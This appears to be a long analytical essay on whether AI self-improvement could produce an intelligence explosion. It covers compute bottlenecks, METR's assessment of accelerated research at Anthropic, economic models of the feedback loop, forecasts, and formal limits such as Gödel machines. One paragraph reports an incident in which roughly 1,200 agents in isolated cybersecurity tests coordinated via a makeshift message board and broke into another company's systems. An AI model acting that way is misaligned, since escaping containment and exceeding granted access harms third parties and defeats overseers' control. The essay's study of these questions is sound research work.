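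A lot depends on how much small experiments reveal about large models. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth of the size of its largest run, it can do a thousand of them with the computing power that run would take. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a constant thousandfold advantage doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. The bottleneck would ease only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, so that they could keep shrinking relative to the largest runs.

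Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether small experiments can predict results at large scale. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research might improve the predictions. But some improvements, such as the transformer, show their full value only at scale. According to an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites, better algorithms made training 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. A laboratory that tested those algorithms only in small experiments would have underrated them.

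AI could also choose its experiments better, by having better ideas or stopping runs early when they go badly. The formula leaves this out because it counts researchers regardless of ability. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The sample is small, and the gain depends on whether AI can acquire research judgement.

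Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that could be run fell. Forethought argues that if such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection. It is weaker evidence that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips, because total compute was growing rapidly and some of the recorded progress came from larger scale.

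Artificial researchers also need chips to run on. Forethought gives the toy example of an unlimited number of AIs doing an experiment's arithmetic themselves, so that labour could in principle replace compute entirely. But the AIs would use far more compute than the experiment. A company has to divide its chips between running researchers and running their experiments, and no public data show how much compute any company uses to run the researchers.

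Forethought guesses that σ for AI research lies between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, compute would hardly matter at first but could become a severe constraint once labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. The lower bound on σ rests largely on a judgement that a ceiling below about thirty is implausible, so anyone who finds such a ceiling plausible has little reason to accept that bound.

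### The time a training run takes

Extra chips don't remove every delay. Eth and Davidson treat fixed compute and the months needed to train each new model as the two main obstacles to a software explosion. If each training run took three months, a laboratory whose researchers worked infinitely fast would still produce only four successive models a year. It could train several at once, but none of them could benefit from the others' capabilities.

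Better software can shorten training time, but efficiency gains used this way can't also make the next model more capable. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in about nine days instead of three months, train a better one in the full three months, or choose something in between.

Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training, which takes much less time. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround, but say it is unclear how far it can go and that direct evidence on the whole question is lacking. Ord showed that a minimum cycle time rules out a mathematical singularity, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

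Data can also cause delays. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 new internet text will probably arrive too slowly to keep AI improving even at its present pace. In programming and mathematics, models can learn from their own successful attempts instead. In biology, the feedback may have to come from laboratory work, which is slower and more expensive. AI research is closer to programming, so a shortage of data might limit a self-improving system's knowledge of the world more than its ability to improve itself.

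### Chips, power and physical limits

The simplest way to ease a shortage of compute is to make more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, or doubling roughly every seven months. If research needed compute and labour in fixed proportions, progress would depend on that growth. It would continue, possibly quite fast, but adding a million AI researchers would not speed it up.

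AI could help design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them, which is how the chip loops in Davidson and colleagues' model gain strength. But somebody still has to build the factories, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that physical work such as chip manufacturing can't speed up without limit and will dampen self-improvement. Shortages of electricity or capital could also slow the growth in compute, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that regulation could hold back the use of AI even after the technical conditions for acceleration are met.

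Physics also sets limits. In 2008 Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing and the brain-research company Numenta, told *IEEE Spectrum* that there would be no singularity because computers can only become so big and so fast. He argued that a self-improving machine would reach the same limit as ordinary progress, and that "we'd just get there a bit faster".

This is a sound objection to infinite growth, but it assumes too much as an objection to an intelligence explosion, because whether self-improvement would be only "a bit faster" is in dispute. If ordinary progress took fifty years to reach the limit and self-improvement took two, the limit would be the same, but the two-year change would be one of the most abrupt events in history. The remark also concerns hardware, and software can improve a great deal before the hardware does.

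Some parts of the software are close to their limits. If the low-level programs that run a network's calculations already use half of a chip's theoretical capacity, improving them can at most double the speed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts that such limits will produce "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper. Progress looks very fast for a while, but the total cost falls by only about half, and any large further savings have to come from the process AI hasn't improved.

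### Lossy self-improvement

The limits discussed so far are on physical inputs, but Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, thinks the research process itself will waste much of the additional labour. In his 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development and expects "socially destabilizing" changes within a few years. But a runaway requires a self-improvement loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency, and he thinks friction will undermine all three conditions. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

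The first source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test. But a leading model has to be good at many things at once, and improving one can damage another. Lambert estimates that more than 90 percent of the difficulty in the later phases of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that "AutoML", software that automatically searches for better network designs, caused excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job.

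The second is that each additional agent helps less. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents gains a lot. Some can make use of thirty or forty, but few could think up three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. Similar models also tend to propose similar solutions, so adding agents leads to more repetition. Interconnects treats the intuition of the best few researchers, and the time experiments take, as the final bottleneck.

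The third limit is organizational. People decide which projects get computing power, and they are unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised. Lambert thinks this slows improvement only slightly, but will continue to do so.

The argument about parallel agents is the most important of these for the growth equation, where repetition lowers λ. A constant but low λ makes a runaway harder without ruling it out. Lambert makes the stronger claim that the benefit of extra agents eventually drops to almost nothing, which resembles Trammell's limit on how much labour research can absorb. But his evidence is mostly about how many agents a person can direct. He asserts that AI managers will soon have the same problem but doesn't show it.

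Some evidence suggests that agents can organize themselves. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation. The agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate, and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nobody had to think up 1,200 tasks for them. But breaking into a computer system is easier to divide up and check than research is, so the incident weakens the claim about supervision more than the claim about repetition.

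### Preventing an explosion, capping it or delaying it

Whitfill and Wu define an explosion as growth that would become infinite if nothing else changed, and a σ below 1 practically rules that out. Chan and colleagues require only that years of progress happen in months, which is possible under a high enough ceiling.

Suppose software now becomes three times as efficient every year, so a hundredfold improvement takes about four years. Then AI takes over the research, the stock of chips stays fixed, and research immediately reaches the highest speed that σ allows. Suppose also that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, research goes twice as fast at first, but the next hundredfold improvement takes eight years instead of four because chips are no longer being added. If σ is 0.71, as in manufacturing, that improvement takes just under three years. If σ is 0.83,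 it takes six months.

In all three cases, compute and labour are complements and growth slows. The first limit prevents an explosion, while the last only caps it after four years' worth of progress in half a year. About 21 months after the takeover, software would have improved a thousandfold, and its growth rate would be back to its starting level and still falling.

Training models and building chip factories mostly lengthen each cycle of improvement, without necessarily reducing what it achieves. If every model took three months to train and each was ten times as efficient as the last, software would still become 10,000 times as efficient in a year. A loop that needed a new generation of chip factories for each step would take years per cycle, and even if it accelerated, people would have time to see it coming.

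## How much AI is speeding up AI research

If AI has begun to speed up its own development, AI companies' records should show it early. In 2026, two companies disclosed some of theirs. People have used the results to support three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI is improving faster than before, that AI's own work caused the change, and that the speed-up will keep growing by itself. An intelligence explosion requires all three. There is fairly good evidence that progress is faster, but only weak evidence that the speed-up will sustain itself.

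### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic paid METR nothing but gave it free use of its models.

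METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not be surprising.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The public index combines results from many tests into one score, so researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. Across public models, a tenfold increase in training compute goes with a rise of about 15 points. Exponential growth in compute therefore appears as a straight line when scores are plotted over time, and a steeper line means faster exponential growth.

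METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the new rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. This is a large change, but it is far short of the explosion that Chan and colleagues define, in which years of progress take months.

The result is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9, depending on the method of analysis. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offered two explanations for that gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

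Estimates of acceleration also depend on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's earlier published estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The best evidence of acceleration therefore comes partly from models that outsiders can't test.

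Outsiders also can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that it had redacted a majority of what the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR's confidence suggests that the missing evidence might strengthen the case, but METR also wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

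Anthropic described its speed-up from AI more cautiously in public than in private, even though it had a motive to exaggerate its progress to investors. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was about to offer shares to the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report Anthropic wrote in August. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

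Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a threshold. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

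### Evidence from OpenAI

On November 22, OpenAI published a record of pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each tenfold increase in compute normally lowers loss by less than the one before.

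This makes it less likely that the acceleration at Anthropic is a quirk of one company's index. It doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are becoming useful seven times as fast, because nobody knows how to convert a fall in loss into an amount of ability. Larger training runs and better data also lower loss, so the trend alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

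METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration at Anthropic, perhaps about 80 percent. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be only 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, so readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust.

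AI progress has sped up before for reasons other than AI's help with research. Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI capability and found acceleration in three of them. The acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which companies used a new method to train to work through a problem at length before answering.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* provides the most direct public evidence of AI's contribution. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer added eight times as much per day as in 2024.

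Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also goes into work that nobody would have done before. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were a real benefit, but they didn't save four years of work, because Anthropic had been putting the job off.

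Coding is also only part of research. In the earlier example of a ten-week project with six weeks of coding, making the coding eight times faster makes the whole project 2.1 times faster. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models, all of which imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is strong. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by the following spring.

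### What researchers say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research explains that a fourfold gain would mean Anthropic would do just as well if its technical staff stopped using AI but worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

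There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI.

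The slowdown finding is now out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models seemed to be speeding developers up in its follow-up trial. But the experiment no longer worked well, because some developers expected so much from AI that they avoided taking part or withheld the tasks where it would help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some of them off. It therefore treated the new estimate as a likely lower bound. The finding that people misjudge their own speed has not gone out of date in the same way, since nobody has shown that they have become better at judging it.

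A survey of technical workers by METR (2026) has this problem. The median respondent said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording, and had made them three times as fast. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey covered different people doing different work, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the gap between them is a reason to trust the survey's upward trend more than its numbers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and found that the results were little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

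### Compute for experiments

Another possible cause is extra computing power for research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company also needs compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Counting that compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

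In Tadepalli's model, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the resulting acceleration (measured on a logarithmic scale). If METR's 80 percent includes the effect of both, AI's labour accounts for only about 44 percent of the total.

Separating the speed-up caused by AI from the speed-up caused by extra compute matters for predicting what happens next. Better software can multiply the number of AI researchers running on the same chips, but extra compute requires either more chips or chips taken from the company's other work. If nearly half of the speed-up came from a one-time shift of chips to research, Anthropic can't repeat it indefinitely. AI arguably still deserves credit for that part, since Anthropic would not have wanted the extra compute without it.

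### Splitting the loop into separate effects

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which nine economists first released in July 2026 and revised in September, offers a way to ask whether the effect will grow by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI keeps speeding up progress in AI even if the amounts of human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. It splits the feedback into effects that researchers can try to measure one at a time:

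1. The return to research is how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows. It is the same quantity as r.
2. The research effect is how much total research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
3. The capability effect is how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient.

The strength of the loop is the product of the return to research, the capability effect and the research effect, and the acceleration sustains itself if that product is greater than 1. The economists put the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They put the capability effect at about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had almost no data on the research effect, so they calculated how large it would have to be for the product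 to reach 1. The result was 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two of Anthropic's models from 2026.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point added about 9 percent. By this estimate, the strength of the loop was about 0.56, which is not enough to sustain an acceleration. The economists think the fourfold figure is very probably too high, and it describes only engineers' own tasks, which are just one input to research.

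The loop was still strong enough to matter. Suppose its strength stays at 0.5. An improvement that people make then leads to half as much further improvement, then a quarter as much, and so on, for a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. In this model, a loop at half the critical strength eventually doubles the rate of progress and keeps it there, provided the other inputs keep growing as before. A strength of 0.75 quadruples the rate, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. METR's finding that progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, therefore doesn't imply that the loop is strong enough to run away.

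The economists still can't rule out a sustained acceleration, for several reasons. The most important is that the 9 percent is an average over about 18 months, and the effect was probably growing. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 percent, which is above the threshold. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

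The threshold is also uncertain. The economists assumed that software efficiency triples each year, but they cite another estimate, covering all stages of a model's development, that it grows tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, below Anthropic's 9 percent. The threshold could just as easily be higher than the economists calculated. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort were growing ninefold a year while efficiency still tripled, the threshold would rise to 31 percent.

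Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, wrote in a July note for METR that an acceleration could fizzle out for many reasons, such as a shortage of data or compute for experiments. They didn't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming. Their conclusion reflects how little anyone knows and doesn't amount to a prediction of an explosion.

An acceleration could also be confined to AI research and other tasks with clear measures of success. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. METR's result is consistent with either, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

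### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects extremely rapid progress. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". By that estimate, fully automating AI research would not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

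His chart of the loop's strength uses the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but shows a much larger gap than the paper does. In the paper, the estimated 9 percent falls short of 15 percent by a factor of less than two. The difference must come from the numbers put into the model. With the paper's other values, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak implies that AI multiplied total research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That range is defensible, since it is close to what one would get by distrusting the fourfold self-report and accounting for the compute that experiments need in addition to labour.

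Naam also supported the estimate by arguing that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that just keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. He argued, too, that there were no signs of acceleration. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, called the case cogent but said it "rests on a lot of assumptions", and remained undecided. Smith also doubted that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expected AI to be far better than humans at most things soon, with or without an intelligence explosion.

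The November evidence most directly weakens the premise that there were no signs of acceleration, which was defensible in September but is now hard to maintain. METR's estimate and OpenAI's loss record both point to faster progress, and both rely on data that Naam could not have seen.

If AI caused 80 percent of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, it is adding 80 percent to the old pace. That is much more than the estimate of the loop's strength implies. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which in the long run makes progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. The two figures could both be right if Anthropic is going through a temporary burst, since a sudden jump in research effort speeds up progress at once, but progress slows again as the easier ideas run out. A year of data can't rule this out. Tadepalli's lower estimate of AI's share would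 also narrow the gap.

The evidence does little to weaken the other premises. METR measured performance on well-specified tasks, so its result is weak evidence about whether messier research is much harder. If Anthropic went faster partly by using far more compute on experiments, that supports Naam's point about resources.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must be making the researchers themselves much more than twice as fast.

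Cotra works backwards from the doubling to the increase in labour needed to produce it. AI capability grows through better software and more training compute, and researchers directly improve only the software. If each had supplied half of the earlier growth, and compute kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Software progress depends on both labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of the software speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates that labour must have grown by a factor of about 10.

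This is the kind of gain Redwood Research had described, in which each researcher in effect gets ten days for every calendar day. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported about a twelvefold gain from internal models. The two figures are strikingly close, but both are rough, and self-reports are the weakest evidence.

The tenfold estimate depends heavily on METR's factor of two, because the argument squares the uncertainty. With equal shares for software and compute, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that labour grew only 2.6-fold, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. Its high figure of 3 implies 25-fold. The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments did not grow faster than before. If Tadepalli is right that it did, a smaller contribution from AI could explain the same acceleration.

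Cotra then finds that if the acceleration compounds, the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. METR compared speeds in only two periods, which is not enough to tell whether the pace will keep rising. A single jump to a faster, steady pace would fit the comparison as well as the first year of an explosion would.

The tenfold figure doesn't establish compounding either. If labour and compute matter equally, ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the research effort. That works out to at most 7.5 percent for each of the 16 or more index points gained since early 2025, half of what the economists' basic calibration requires. Cotra's case holds only if the most recent gains were much more productive than the average. That is possible, but the published data can't confirm it.

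Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a similar leap. It argues that even if Claude never develops good research judgement, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration", because each person will direct far more work. But if people still have to choose every direction, their time limits the speedup, as in Amdahl's law. Directing ten times as much work would be a large one-time gain. Gains compound only if each new model further increases how much useful work one person can direct, or takes over some of the directing.

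METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR had seen the internal data, so its finding is some evidence against the prediction that a shortage of compute will stop the process very soon. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

### Forecasts

Forecasters had mostly not expected acceleration so soon. In a METR study from August 2025, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) gave an 8 percent chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. The median expert gave 20 percent. Effective compute combines training compute and software efficiency. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

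Expectations have since changed a lot. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In November the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads. He concluded that Claude would be leading the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. OpenAI wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could conceivably bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

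The AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a chance of between 35 and 65 percent that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so the forecast is not independent support for runaway self-improvement. If that speed-up turns out to be a single jump, much of the reason for the earlier dates disappears.

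## How a system can tell that a change is an improvement

Faster research produces better AI only if someone or something can tell which changes help. In AI companies, people still do much of this judging, with the help of tests. A system that improved itself without people would have to judge its own changes, and its mistakes could build up because each version makes the next. A version with poor judgement might accept a change that made the next version's judgement worse.

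### Proof: the Gödel machine

The most demanding solution is to make no change without first proving that it will help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that works this way. Its name comes from the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The machine works as follows:

1. It starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and another program that searches for proofs.
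2. It also has a list of axioms. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the machine's code, along with attempted proofs about them.
4. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.
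5. When it finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

Step 4 compares making the present rewrite with searching further. Further searching might turn up a better rewrite, so a proof that the present one is the better choice also covers those later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that every change the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its utility function. The machine doesn't always need to calculate the utilities, only to show which is higher. It might easily prove, for example, that making part of the proof searcher twice as fast is worth the moment it takes to change the code.

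The difficulty is finding the proofs. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that write proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. If the programming language has 20 instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets one part in 20⁵⁰ (about 10⁶⁵) of that time. The search is "optimal" only in a sense that ignores constant factors like this one. A Gödel machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would first have to find the proof that justifies the switch.

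The proofs also depend on the axioms. Axioms for a computer chip are easy to write. But nobody knows how to write axioms from which one could prove that a new training method will make a language model better at chemistry, which is the kind of claim AI researchers need to check.

### What a system can't prove

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Yampolskiy (2015) collected this and many other possible limits on self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

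Rice's theorem implies that no program can examine every other program and always determine correctly whether it has some interesting property of behaviour, such as being very intelligent. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, prove a related result, that no general procedure can decide whether a program's modification to itself is an improvement. Schmidhuber had already replied to the argument from Rice's theorem, saying that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. Yampolskiy also grants that the theorem is less of a problem for programs designed with a specific goal than for programs picked arbitrarily.

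A useful formal system also can't prove that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1, could therefore prove anything and would be useless. Suppose a machine is to hand over to a successor that will act on whatever it proves from the same axioms. To approve the successor in general, the machine would need to prove that everything provable from those axioms is true, which it can't do. It could instead approve a successor with weaker axioms, but if this were repeated, each generation could prove less than the last. A change that only speeds up a calculation should cause less trouble, because the machine can check that the results are the same.

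Yampolskiy also sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but it confuses two senses of "can". In the proof, a program can't solve a certain problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. Since the rewriting was part of how it reached the solution, Yampolskiy concludes that the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the starting assumption. There is no contradiction if the program couldn't solve the problem as it was but could become able to, just as someone who can't speak Finnish today could learn it in three years.

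Yampolskiy's survey includes a result by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney on how much complexity a program can gain by improving itself. Mahoney measures a program's complexity by the length of its shortest possible description. If a program improves itself repeatedly without any outside input, one can describe its nth version as "run the first version's improvement process n times". The length of that description grows only with the logarithm of n, so even the millionth version contains at most about 20 bits more than the first, apart from a fixed overhead. But a program can be simple by this measure and still be very capable. A very short program that examines every possible continuation of a chess game would play perfectly if it had enough time. The result also doesn't apply to a system that runs experiments, because such a system gets information from outside.

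Yampolskiy also describes some more practical obstacles. A change may make a system better at chess but worse at poker, and somebody has to decide whether that is progress. Nobody has a good way to test for intelligence above the tester's own level. Small errors that do no immediate harm are hard to detect, and they may accumulate over generations until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far from any absolute limit on intelligence, so a system could become superintelligent by our standards before reaching one.

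### Testing instead of proving

None of these theorems prevents a system from finding improvements by trial. Evolution produced the human brain this way, without any proofs. Even for an undecidable question, a procedure may work in nearly all the cases that matter. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop running, but programmers still write programs that stop.

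Smaller improvements take more testing to detect. Suppose a system solves 50 percent of the tasks in a large collection, and a change raises this to 60 percent. Running each version on about 200 randomly chosen tasks is usually enough to distinguish a gain of that size from luck. If the change raises the rate only to 52 percent, it takes about 5,000 tasks per version, although using the same tasks for both versions can reduce the number. As a system gets better and the remaining improvements get smaller, testing them can become a large part of the cost of research.

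A system that tries many changes will accept some useless ones by chance. If its test passes one useless change in twenty, it will keep about five of every hundred it tries. Liu, Feng and colleagues report in their November 2026 survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It*, that researchers have begun to build statistical safeguards against this into self-modifying systems. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems rely on statistical estimates or test scores instead of Schmidhuber's guarantees.

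All this assumes that the test can distinguish good results from bad ones. That is often easy with a computer program, because one can run it, but much harder with an essay, a plan or open-ended research.

### Models that judge their own answers

One option is for a model to judge its own work. This can succeed because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give 8,633, but only a moment to check that 89 and 97 do. Researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap. If a model is better at judging answers than at producing them, it can produce many answers, keep those it judges correct, and train on them.

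Suppose a model gets 30 percent of its answers right. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 90 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 27 correct ones and 14 wrong ones, so 66 percent of the accepted answers are correct. Training on these could make the model considerably better. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, selection would not raise the share of correct answers above 30 percent.

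Repeating the process may not bring the same gain. The model accepted the 14 wrong answers because it couldn't detect the errors in them, and if it makes the same misjudgements next time, it will accept them again. Those errors were 14 percent of all its answers but are 34 percent of the answers it trains on, so training may make them more common. A self-judging loop can therefore improve quickly at first and then stall, even though the model keeps generating new answers.

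Early experiments with language models mostly found that self-revision brought limited gains or made answers worse. In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it without further training. Zhang and colleagues report that its gains levelled off after a few rounds. In a 2024 paper, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models without outside feedback couldn't reliably correct their own reasoning and often made it worse. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of self-review and 89 percent after two. Huang and colleagues also pointed out that some earlier successes had depended on using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

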